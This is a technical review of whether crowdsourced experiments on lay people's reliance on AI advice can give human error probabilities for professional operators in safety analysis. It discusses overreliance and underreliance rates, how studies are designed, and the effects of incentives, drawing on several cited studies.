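# Using Crowdsourced Studies of AI Advice to Estimate Error Rates for Professional Operators

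## How AI advice leads to human error, and what would have to transfer

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the branch of safety engineering that identifies the errors people may make in running a hazardous system and estimates the probability of each. Analysts now need these estimates for workplaces where an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice. They may want the probability that a control-room operator follows a wrong recommendation when a plant is in trouble, or that a radiologist accepts a wrong reading of an X-ray. Both are professional operators, which means they are trained and often licensed, do the task as a job, and answer for the result. Most of the measured rates, however, come from lay participants, who have no training or job experience in the task and whom researchers usually recruit through an online platform. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,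 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice, and 20 of them used novices.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) paid 240 people £2.50 each, through the platform Prolific, to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI model assessed every price and was wrong on a quarter of them. Participants who saw only the model's assessment accepted 56.2% of the wrong advice. The researchers had excluded car dealers and appraisers, and no participant lost money by misjudging a car. Judging car prices was a proxy task, a simplified task that stands in for the real one. The paper introduces the problem with the example of a radiologist who combines scans, patient history and laboratory results. Whether an analyst can apply the 56.2% to that radiologist is a question of transfer, which means using a result from one population and setting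 to estimate something about another.

### Error probabilities and kinds of error

A human error probability (HEP) is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error, for a defined task and context. In *A Framework to Collect Human Reliability Analysis Data for Nuclear Power Plants*, Park, Ulrich and colleagues (2022) explain that analysts of nuclear plants start from a nominal HEP for the type of task and adjust it for performance shaping factors. These are conditions such as experience, stress or complexity that raise or lower the probability, usually through a multiplier. Their simulator study counted a slip as an error even if the operator corrected it, whereas experiments on AI advice usually score only the final answer.

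Many of the nominal values are old. Several widely used methods draw on a dataset collected from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, mostly outside the nuclear industry, that included a good deal of expert judgment. An analyst can try to fit an AI adviser into an existing category, such as the quality of the human-machine interface or the operator's training. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) considers this the easy part of the problem, but points out that nobody set the values in those categories with AI systems in mind.

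HRA distinguishes errors of omission, failing to do something the task requires, from errors of commission, doing something wrong. AI advice can lead to both. A radiologist may miss a fracture because the software did not flag it, or report a nonexistent fracture because the software flagged one. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, can cause either error. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how omissions arise when people review safety documents with an AI system and take the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, even where the system could not have detected the problem.

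Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct AI advice, whatever the cause. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct advice that they reject. Overreliance does not require automation bias, since someone can check a case carefully and still reach the same wrong answer as the AI.

The two errors can have very different consequences. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the example of community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Which error is worse depends on the job, though. If a warning is the only sign that a pump is failing, an operator who dismisses it may have no safe routine to fall back on.

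### Own answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on AI advice use a two-step design, also known as a judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final prediction. Comparing the two answers shows who switched, and whether the switch corrected a mistake or created one. As *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues, the first answer also lets researchers compare the final decisions with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's information with the AI's.

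When the answer is a number, studies usually measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted). Someone who first says 40, is advised 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. To turn this measure of influence into an error rate, someone must first decide how far off an estimate has to be to count as an error.

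The two-step design has also produced a narrower definition of overreliance than the one above. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when the person was right at first, the advice was wrong, and the person changed their answer. The reasoning is that when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 people receive wrong advice. Forty had already chosen the same wrong answer and keep it. The other 60 were right at first, but 20 of them switch to the wrong answer. The overreliance rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%, on the earlier definition and 20 out of 60, or 33%, on the narrower one. An analyst who wants the probability of an error after wrong advice needs the 60%, while the 33% is a better guide to how much damage the advice itself did.

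Published rates can look very different for this reason alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were right at first. That figure isn't comparable to the 56.2% from the used-car experiment. Even within the question-answering study, the rate rose above 10% when two AI advisers agreed on a wrong answer.

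In a one-step design, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. The used-car experiment used this design. The researcher can still count how often people accept wrong advice, but cannot tell who changed their mind.

Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement may also affect their behaviour. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (the one-step group), and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis (the two-step group). On the findings with the most reliable reference labels, when the AI was wrong, the one-step group was also wrong in 38% of cases and the two-step group in 34%. With standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points, that gap could easily be chance,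 although the one-step group agreed with the AI slightly more often overall (91% against 89%, p = 0.04).

I find nothing in those figures to suggest large-scale switching.

The radiologists in the two-step experiment made each diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. They revised only 5% of the diagnoses on which the AI disagreed with them, so most of their errors under wrong advice were probably ones they had already made. Many workplaces show the AI's output from the start, and a two-step experiment may somewhat underestimate the error rate there.

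### From two rates to a probability of error

In a task with two possible answers, a person can end up wrong by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting right advice, and in no other way. The probability of a final error is therefore

P(final error) = P(AI wrong) × P(accept | AI wrong) + P(AI right) × P(reject | AI right)

where the vertical bar means "given that". P(accept | AI wrong) is the overreliance rate and P(reject | AI right) is the underreliance rate. Take some illustrative values: the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, overreliance is 60% and underreliance is 15%. Then

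0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.06 + 0.135 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

Now replace the AI with a better one that is wrong in 1% of cases, and suppose that people treat its advice in the same way:

0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.006 + 0.1485 = 0.1545, or 15.45%.

The AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the final error rate falls by only about a fifth, because 96% of the remaining errors come from rejecting good advice. The analyst asked about operators following wrong recommendations, which now happens in 0.6% of cases instead of 6%. When a recommendation is wrong, the probability that the operator follows it is still 60%.

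An overall accuracy score cannot serve as a human error probability (HEP) because it mixes two errors that have different opportunities to occur, and the experimenter sets the mixture by choosing how often the AI is wrong. Each conditional rate has its own counts of errors and opportunities. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra put a known numerator and denominator from the same context first among the features of ideal data. An analyst with the two conditional rates can take the AI's error rate from tests of the real system and put all three into the formula.

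The used-car experiment shows that higher overall accuracy can hide greater overreliance. Participants who saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, along with explanations, were 66.9% accurate, against 61.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. Their underreliance was lower (22.6% against 32.2%), but their overreliance was higher (64.6% against 56.2%). As a share of all trials, accepted errors rose by 2.0 percentage points and mistaken rejections fell by 7.2. The richer display therefore does more harm than good wherever accepting a wrong recommendation is more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The rise in overreliance is uncertain, since a test across all four versions of the display found no detectable difference on the trials with wrong advice (p = 0.218).

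The share of advice that people follow doesn't determine their error rate either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a case where the AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow 66.7% of its recommendations. Their accuracy is 100% if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

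The formula needs another term when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can then reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. The second calculation above also assumed that people's behaviour would stay the same as the AI improved, but people who see an AI error once a year may check the advice less than people who see one in every four cases.

### What might transfer

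Lay participants accepted 56.2% of wrong advice. The most ambitious inference is that this absolute rate transfers, so operators will also accept about 56%. That holds only if the differences between the two groups and their settings have no effect on the rate, or happen to cancel out.

Less has to transfer if an analyst uses only the ratio between two conditions. Overreliance in the used-car experiment was 1.15 times as high with the richest display as with the plainest, and an analyst might multiply an operator error rate from another source by that ratio. This requires the ratio to be the same for study participants and operators, and there is reason to doubt that it generally is. Xing and colleagues cite a driving study by Patten and colleagues in which complex tasks raised the error rate from 21% to 32% among inexperienced drivers and from 12% to 25% among experienced ones, ratios of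 about 1.5 and 2.1. Applying the inexperienced drivers' ratio to the experienced drivers would have predicted an error rate of 18% on complex tasks, compared with the actual 25%.

The effect went in the same direction for both groups of drivers. Knowing the direction is sometimes enough, for instance when an analyst is choosing between two displays, but it doesn't give the probability of an error.

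The last candidate is the mechanism that produces the error. One example is anchoring, in which a person starts from the AI's answer and adjusts too little. Fogliato and colleagues found signs of anchoring among their radiologists, but mainly on non-critical findings. The one-step group confirmed 76% of the AI's flags on non-critical findings and the two-step group 65%; on critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs to be replicated. If it is, the same mechanism can operate in professionals but be weak in the cases that matter most for safety. Knowing the mechanism helps an analyst decide which errors to look for, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

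### Five differences between lay participants and operators

Lay participants and professional operators differ in expertise, incentives, stakes, task familiarity and work setting, so a comparison between them often changes several of these at once.

| Difference | Meaning | Typical online experiment | Typical professional work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knowledge and skill in the field | None | Years of training, often a licence |
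| Incentives | What the person gains or loses by the answer | A small fee, sometimes a bonus | Salary, reputation, licence |
| Stakes | What a wrong answer does to other people or the plant | Nothing | Possible injury or damage |
| Task familiarity | Practice with this particular task and tool | Minutes | Months or years, but little practice with rare emergencies |
| Setting | Team, procedures, time on the job, how rare AI errors are | Alone, one short session, frequent AI errors | Colleagues, written procedures, long shifts, rare AI errors |

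A licensed operator can face an unfamiliar emergency, and a volunteer who has judged several hundred near-identical cases can know the task well without being an expert. The method that Xing and colleagues document therefore treats expertise and task familiarity separately. Familiarity with the scenario is one of three factors that set the base error probability, while training is one of 17 that adjust it. Incentives and stakes are also easy to confuse. A bonus for correct answers gives a volunteer a reason to try harder, but it doesn't make a wrong answer harmful to anyone.

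The setting can change the error rate even when the person stays the same. Park and colleagues used a simplified reactor simulator for one person. It could not produce four of the 22 task types in a database from full control-room simulators because those tasks need a second person, such as when a supervisor directs a colleague to operate a control. A volunteer alone at a computer has no colleague to catch an error or pass one on.

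The rarity of AI errors is probably the hardest part of the setting to reproduce. Skogstad and colleagues warn that an analyst can easily overestimate the reliability of people who hardly ever have to intervene. Participants in an experiment where every fourth recommendation is wrong get regular reminders to check, which operators of a good industrial system seldom get. Expertise may therefore lower operators' overreliance relative to laypeople's while the setting raises it, and a single adjustment for "professionals" would hide which effect is stronger.

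## What online experiments with lay participants measure

### Who takes part

Few participants in experiments on AI advice do the job that the experiment imitates. For *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 80 papers from the main computing conferences of 2018 to 2021. Most of the experiments used tasks from fields where mistakes are serious, such as criminal justice, medicine and finance. Many of those tasks require expertise, but experts seldom took part. Lai, Chen and colleagues considered it unclear whether results from online workers would hold for judges or doctors.

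Researchers often chose tasks based on which datasets were available. For example, several research groups used a public file of US census records from 1994 and asked participants whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Lai and colleagues also sort tasks by what determines the right answer. When the task is to say what a photograph shows, human judgement determines it, and a participant who looks carefully can usually see that the AI is wrong. Whether a hotel review is fake depends on who wrote it, which careful reading may not reveal. A participant who accepts wrong advice about the photograph has probably had a lapse of attention, but one who accepts wrong advice about the review may have had no way to catch the error. An analyst who applies a rate from these studies to an operator needs to know which of these situations the operator is in.

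The participants had changed little by April 2026, when Raees and Papangelis published their review. They selected 22 experiments that measured reliance by behaviour rather than by questionnaire. By their count, 20 used novices and two used "domain/AI users", but their study-by-study list describes one of those two samples only as "general". The average sample was 309 people (standard deviation 274), and seven of the experiments used a simulated AI instead of a working one.

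In the review, ten of the 22 experiments (45%) used a task that did not match the participants' expertise. Twenty used novices, but some of the tasks, such as planning trips and judging film reviews, need no training. In other experiments, online workers approved loans and prescribed drugs. A second review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), argues that the field largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions.

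The 22 experiments provide limited data on error rates. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report overreliance, and only eight report both overreliance and underreliance. The overreliance figures also may not be comparable. In an appendix, Raees and Papangelis define the overreliance rate as the number of correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by the number of cases where the first answer and the advice disagreed. The denominator includes cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong.

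In the made-up group of 100 people who receive wrong advice, 60 were right at first and 20 of those then switch, so overreliance is 60% or 33% under the two definitions given earlier. If another 300 people receive right advice, 100 of them after a wrong first answer, there are 160 disagreements in total, and the appendix formula gives 20 out of 160, or 12.5%. If the AI were better and 900 people received right advice, 300 of them after a wrong first answer, the same formula would give 20 out of 360, or 5.6%, even though nobody's response to wrong advice had changed. A rate with this denominator can't serve as an HEP, because it falls whenever the AI improves.

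### Three experiments with numbers

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used the census records. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant saw eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and years of education, and predicted whether that person's income exceeded $50,000. For each fact, participants also saw the percentage of people with that characteristic who earned more than $50,000, which was meant to stand in for an expert's background knowledge. They completed 20 practice cases, then 40 real ones in the two-step design, with feedback after each. They earned $3, plus 5 cents for every correct final answer and minus 2 cents for every wrong one, for an average of $4.16 for half an hour.

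In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who were shown the AI's confidence adopted its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, but their final accuracy did not detectably improve. Zhang and colleagues favour the explanation that the cases on which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, so participants who distrusted the AI on those cases had no better answer of their own. An operator who can inspect a pump has information that the AI lacks, and might gain more from the same display.

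Zhang and colleagues report how often people switched to the AI's answer or agreed with it, but they don't separate right advice from wrong advice, so their paper gives no overreliance rate. Their follow-up experiment on explanations added only nine participants. It found no effect on switching or accuracy, but with so few participants it could have missed a substantial effect.

Participants in the hotel-review experiment had almost no ability to do the task unaided. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a set of Chicago hotel reviews, covering 20 hotels, in which half the reviews were genuine and the rest were fakes written by paid workers. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged whether 20 reviews were genuine. This took about 11 minutes and paid $1 plus 2 cents per correct answer. Participants without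 help were right 51% of the time, about chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Those who saw the AI's prediction were right 61.9% of the time, and those who were also told that it was about 87% accurate were right 74.6% of the time.

The text of the paper does not give acceptance rates for right and wrong advice as numbers, but for one condition they follow from two figures that it does give. Let A be the share of final answers that are correct, T the share that agree with the AI, e the AI's error rate, and b the overreliance rate. When the advice is right, agreeing with it and being correct are the same thing. A and T can therefore differ only on the cases with wrong advice, where people who accept it add to T and people who reject it add to A:

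T − A = e × b − e × (1 − b), and so b = 1/2 + (T − A) / (2e)

When the display highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, participants agreed with the AI 78.7% of the time (T) and were correct 72.5% of the time (A). The AI's error rate (e) was 13%, so overreliance was 0.5 + 0.062/0.26, or about 74%, and underreliance was about 21%. The same calculation works for any experiment with two possible answers that reports accuracy, agreement and the AI's error rate.

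These participants accepted about 79% of right advice and 74% of wrong advice, a difference that Lai and Tan did not find statistically significant. People who cannot tell a fake review from a genuine one have no reason to reject one verdict rather than another. Someone who ignores the advice and tosses a coin will also be counted as accepting half of the wrong advice, so a two-answer task can show 50% overreliance even if the AI has no influence. The figure would be much lower for an operator choosing at random among ten possible faults.

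The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is the most recent of the three, and its advice came from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Its participants were closer to real users than those in the other two, because the researchers accepted only people who had bought or evaluated a used car. The model judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Showing participants the first two verdicts raised overreliance from 62.5% to 75% on cars where those verdicts agreed, but left it at about 53% to 54% on cars where they disagreed. The model's overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars in both groups, so agreement between the first two verdicts was no evidence that the overall verdict was correct. Only eight cars in each group had wrong advice, so the overreliance figures are imprecise.

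| | Income | Hotel reviews | Used cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 72 | 80 per condition | 240 |
| Payment | $4.16 on average | $1 plus 2 cents per correct answer | £2.50 |
| Cases per person | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| Accuracy of people alone | 65% | 51% | Not measured |
| Feedback after each case | Yes | No, only in training | No |
| Wrong advice accepted | Not reported | About 74% (one condition, calculated) | 56% to 65% |
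| Right advice rejected | Not reported | About 21% (one condition, calculated) | 23% to 32% |

### What happens when researchers try to improve reliance

Much of this research tests whether adding something to the advice, usually an explanation, helps people use it better. The hotel reviews are a poor setting for that test because the AI is far more accurate than the participants, so anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they also follow its errors more often. Lai and Tan found that highlighting words at random made people accept the AI's verdicts more often, as did telling them that the AI was only 50% accurate instead of giving no figure.

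*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and answered questions from the US law school admission test. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

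Mishra and colleagues found a milder version of this. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a clear effect. Acceptance of wrong advice was also slightly higher with explanations, at 62.3% compared with 60.0%, but that difference could easily be chance. Participants became somewhat more accurate, as expected when people follow mostly correct advice more often.

In *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), three interventions designed to improve reliance on a language model's advice reduced overreliance but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, which would mean accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing the advice in one of the three forms. In some contexts, people became more confident after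 relying on the advice when they shouldn't have, or after failing to rely on it when they should have.

Interventions against overreliance or underreliance usually change how much advice people accept, but do little to help them tell good advice from bad. An analyst who reads that a warning label cut overreliance by a third should check the underreliance rate before concluding that the label helped. With only one of the two rates, the analyst can't distinguish a display that helps people catch errors from one that makes them reject the AI's advice altogether.

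### How the design sets the rate

The rates in the table depend on how the researchers designed the studies. Most of their design choices are sensible for comparing two displays, but they make the rates misleading as estimates of the probability of an error at work.

The most important difference from professional work is how often the AI is wrong. In the used-car experiment, 240 people made 3,840 judgements, 960 of them with wrong advice. Had the AI been wrong in 1% of cases, only about 38 judgements would have involved wrong advice. The standard error of the overreliance rate would have risen from about 1.6 percentage points to about 8, even if all the judgements were independent. Getting back to 960 would have taken 6,000 participants and £15,000 in payments instead of £600. Researchers therefore make errors common. Each participant in the used-car experiment saw about four errors in 17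 minutes, and these were reminders to check the advice, which operators seldom get.

Errors are frequent partly because of which cases the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues' model was right 84% of the time on ordinary census records, but 75% in the experiment. They sorted its predictions into five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, and drew eight cases from each band for every participant. Since the model's confidence matched how often it was right, its expected accuracy was the average of the bands' midpoints: (55 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 75%.

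This selection also changed the kind of errors people saw. By the same arithmetic, 64% of the AI's errors in the experiment came from the two least confident bands, and only 16% came from predictions made with more than 80% confidence. In ordinary use, a larger share of the errors would probably come with high confidence, and people who can see the confidence score are most inclined to follow those errors. Their overreliance could well be higher outside the experiment.

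The used-car data suggest how much the choice of cases can matter. In their statistical model of who answered correctly, Mishra and colleagues estimated separately how much participants differed from one another and how much cars did. Differences between participants were practically zero once the model allowed for the display they saw and for questionnaire answers such as their knowledge of cars. Differences between cars were large, with a standard deviation of 0.93 on the log-odds scale. If 64% of people judged a typical car correctly, about 41% would be correct on a car one standard deviation harder and about 82% on a car one standard deviation easier. The same people might have had a noticeably different overreliance rate with another set of 64 cars.

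Expertise may still matter. The sample contained no dealers or appraisers, and 16 judgements per person is a small number for detecting individual differences. When the advice was wrong, participants who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to override it (p = 0.025).

Experimenters also choose whether to give participants feedback. Zhang and colleagues told participants after every case whether they and the AI had been right, so a participant could learn that the AI failed about one time in four. The car buyers got no such feedback. Without it, people have to judge the adviser by how plausible its advice seems and how often it agrees with them. Operators fall between these two cases. Some learn within minutes that a recommendation was wrong, while a radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient.

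All three experiments were also short, so they measure how people treat an adviser they have just met. Raees and Papangelis list changes in reliance over time among the gaps in the field. An operator who has used a system for two years has had time to learn its weaknesses, but also to stop checking its advice. An analyst can't tell from a session of 11 or 17 minutes which of these effects will dominate.

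Participants usually have less information than a real worker would. The readers of hotel reviews had only the text, and Lai and Tan concede that text alone can never prove a review is genuine, since a cheat could copy a genuine one word for word. A website's investigators could also look at the account that posted it. The car buyers couldn't inspect the car, test-drive it or question the seller. This lack of information should increase overreliance, because some people who doubt the advice will have no way to confirm their doubts.

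The software can also prevent participants from catching errors in other ways. In the income experiment, whenever participants could see the AI's prediction and their first answer matched it, the program recorded that answer as final without asking again. Anyone who had made the same mistake as the AI could not reconsider. None of the three experiments let people postpone a decision or ask a colleague.

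In the seven experiments with a simulated AI, the researchers decided which answers it would get wrong. This gave them exact control over the number and type of errors, but Lai and colleagues point out that the complex behaviour of a real model is difficult to imitate. Measured overreliance will be too low if the invented errors are more obvious than real ones, and too high if they are subtler.

These choices bias the measured rate in different directions. Frequent errors probably lower overreliance compared with the workplace, and missing information probably raises it. A safety analyst can't assume that a lay rate overestimates the rate for professionals just because the participants were untrained.

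### A different question to the same kind of people

Some experiments show participants an explanation and ask them to predict the AI's answer, instead of asking them to make the decision the AI is supposed to support. The theory is that people who understand the system will also use it well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that theory in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, using a simulated AI and pictures of meals whose fat content had to be judged. In one online experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer. In another, participants judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. In a smaller in-person study, participants thought aloud as they worked.

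Results from the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. Both online experiments used lay participants, so changing the task was enough to change the results, even without a difference in expertise. Participants' ratings of trust and preference also did not predict how well they performed with the AI.

If results change when participants answer a different question about the same kind of meal, an analyst should be reluctant to apply them to X-rays, where the people, the consequences and the working conditions also differ. But the finding is about how types of explanation compare, and it doesn't show that overreliance rates differ between any two particular tasks. The decision task was also itself a proxy for real decisions, since nobody was going to eat the meals.

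The analyst can set aside experiments in which people only predict the AI's answer. These participants have no chance to accept or reject advice, and the number of such chances is the denominator of an HEP.

### What lay experiments do well

The main argument for using lay participants is that some experiments would not happen without them. Zhang and colleagues say that testing real experts can be extremely expensive, and defend using lay people instead to study general patterns of behaviour. By contrast, Lai and Tan tested nine versions of their display with 80 lay participants each, and paid each person at most $1.40, or about $1,000 at most for all 720.

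Larger samples give more precise estimates. The experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists was too small to show whether its two groups really differed in overreliance. A researcher with several hundred online participants can detect smaller differences, and can more easily repeat the experiment when the result is surprising. Online experiments can still have small groups, however. Zhang and colleagues divided their 72 participants among eight conditions, which left nine in each.

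Participants are randomly assigned to displays, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to reflect the kind of people in them. Workplaces seldom assign displays at random. If a hospital gives a new display to its busiest department first, that department's error rate will reflect both the display and the workload. Random assignment makes the comparison between displays trustworthy for the people and cases in the experiment. It doesn't make the absolute error rate more trustworthy, because that rate still depends on the design choices described above.

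Because online experiments cost little, researchers can change the wording of a warning, the order of information or the AI's error rate one at a time, and drop the versions that make no difference. They can also look for unexpected problems. One experiment showed that people are less likely to catch a model's errors when the same model gives two verdicts that agree. A designer of control-room displays could take that as a reason to test the same feature with operators, without assuming that the effect will be as large or appear at all.

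The actual users of some systems are lay people. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a used car is overpriced has no professional licence or training, like the participants in the used-car experiment. The participants then match the users, but the stakes, setting and choice of cases still differ. For example, a real buyer who misjudges a car could lose thousands of euros.

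## Effort, pay and stakes among online participants

The participants in the experiments described so far could lose a few cents at most by accepting wrong advice. If they accepted it because they didn't bother to check, higher stakes should make them check more often, and their overreliance rate may overestimate the rate among operators. Higher stakes would change little if they couldn't have spotted the error anyway.

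A rough model keeps the two causes apart. Suppose a person checks the advice in a share c of cases, and a check exposes wrong advice with probability d. Anyone who doesn't check, or who checks and finds nothing, accepts the advice. Then

overreliance = 1 − c × d

Higher stakes can raise c, while d depends on the person's ability and the information available. With made-up numbers, if d is 90%, doubling c from 40% to 80% cuts overreliance from 64% to 28%. If d is 10%, the same increase cuts it only from 96% to 92%. An experiment on a task that lay people can't do will therefore find a small effect of pay, even if the participants try much harder. The same extra effort could reduce overreliance far more among people who know the job.

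### Mazes, where checking works

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, in which people accept advice unchecked when the effort of checking outweighs what they stand to gain from a right answer. They tested this with mazes in which only one of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In pilot studies, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so they were able to catch errors. Someone picking an exit at random would agree with a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time.

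The five studies had 731 participants from Prolific, who normally received $4 for 20 minutes. Without an explanation, overreliance was higher on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. On the largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so participants could find the error by following the line. A written list of the moves, which takes more work to check, did not detectably reduce overreliance. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the error obvious. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong advice, but that is a very small group.

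The fourth study varied the pay. Its 114 participants solved the largest mazes, half of them with the highlighted path. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the higher bonus divided the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 2.5, which would lower an overreliance rate of 50% to 28% and a rate of 20% to 9%. Highlighting the path, which made the advice easier to check, had a larger effect than the 50-fold increase in pay, with an estimate of 2.47, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 8%.

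The effect of pay might be smaller for people who see only one rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave each participant both rates because people judge a reward by comparing it with another. Each participant also saw wrong advice on only about four mazes.

Under the cost-benefit account, operators may have no more to gain from checking an AI's answer than online participants do, because their stakes are much higher but they have far fewer AI errors to find. The AI in the pay study was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, so a perfect check was worth an average of 0.25 × $0.50, or 12.5 cents per maze. If an AI were wrong once in 1,000 cases, a perfect check would be worth that much only if a correct answer paid $125. People who seldom find an error also have little reason to think that checking is worthwhile.

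### Hotel reviews, where checking rarely helps

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested the effect of pay on the fake-review task, where people without help do about as well as chance. The 85 participants from Mechanical Turk judged 16 hotel reviews in the two-step design, and the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half. One group received fixed pay, while the other could lose part of a bonus with each wrong answer. The researchers used losses because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A wrong answer cost 80 cents out of $2 on the eight "high-stakes" reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the eight "low-stakes" reviews.

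Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus at risk. On the high-stakes reviews, participants were more likely than the fixed-pay group to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice (p = 0.008). They were no better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong (p = 0.995), and on the low-stakes reviews they were worse at it (p = 0.013). The reported effect sizes were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

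Compared with fixed pay, the threat of losing money did not reduce overreliance on AI advice for either high-stakes or low-stakes reviews. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure did reduce overreliance, but they cite a count of switches to correct advice, which measures underreliance. Participants facing the threat resisted wrong advice better on high-stakes reviews than on low-stakes ones, but on the low-stakes reviews they did worse than the fixed-pay group.

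The payment rule may have weakened the test because the larger bonus was worth more only to people who could do the task. Three wrong answers eliminated the $2 high-stakes bonus, so someone guessing on all eight high-stakes reviews had only about a 14% chance of keeping any of it. On average, a guesser would keep about 9 cents of that bonus and 60 cents of the low-stakes one.

Haduong and Smith later revised the study, using 302 Prolific workers and adding a time limit. The first version had presented pressure as an improvement, but in the revised version some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of advice and others made it worse. Time pressure gave the poorest results. The mazes and the hotel reviews differ in many ways, but as the rough model predicts, money helped more when participants could find the error by trying than when almost nobody could find it.

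### Apartment prices and the weight of advice

Pay can also make people follow advice more closely. In Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, almost 1,500 people each estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two-thirds then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers paid some participants a fixed amount, some according to their accuracy, and some according to their rank against others.

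Among participants who saw ordinary AI advice, pay for accuracy raised the weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on the rest. Competition had a smaller effect, between 0.05 and 0.07. With ordinary AI advice, participants paid for accuracy also spent about 24 seconds longer on the first apartment than those on fixed pay. The difference fell to 8 seconds over the next four apartments and was too small to detect over the last five. Much of the extra effort had worn off within ten estimates, and an operator makes far more decisions than that in a working week.

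An early abstract, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that financial incentives also improved performance. The later analysis found no detectable improvement in the accuracy of final estimates. Greiner and colleagues suspect that large differences between participants, both in their first estimates and in their use of advice, hid any gain. The early abstract also cites two older experiments, from 1986 and 1990, in which rewards reduced reliance on the algorithm. Participants seemed to put the extra effort into their own judgement instead. Incentives can therefore increase or reduce reliance, depending on the task.

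The apartment task rewarded participants for moving most of the way towards every recommendation from the algorithm, even if they couldn't tell good ones from bad ones. When Greiner and colleagues predicted the true price from the algorithm's estimate and the participant's own first estimate, the coefficients were about 0.85 and 0.05, respectively.

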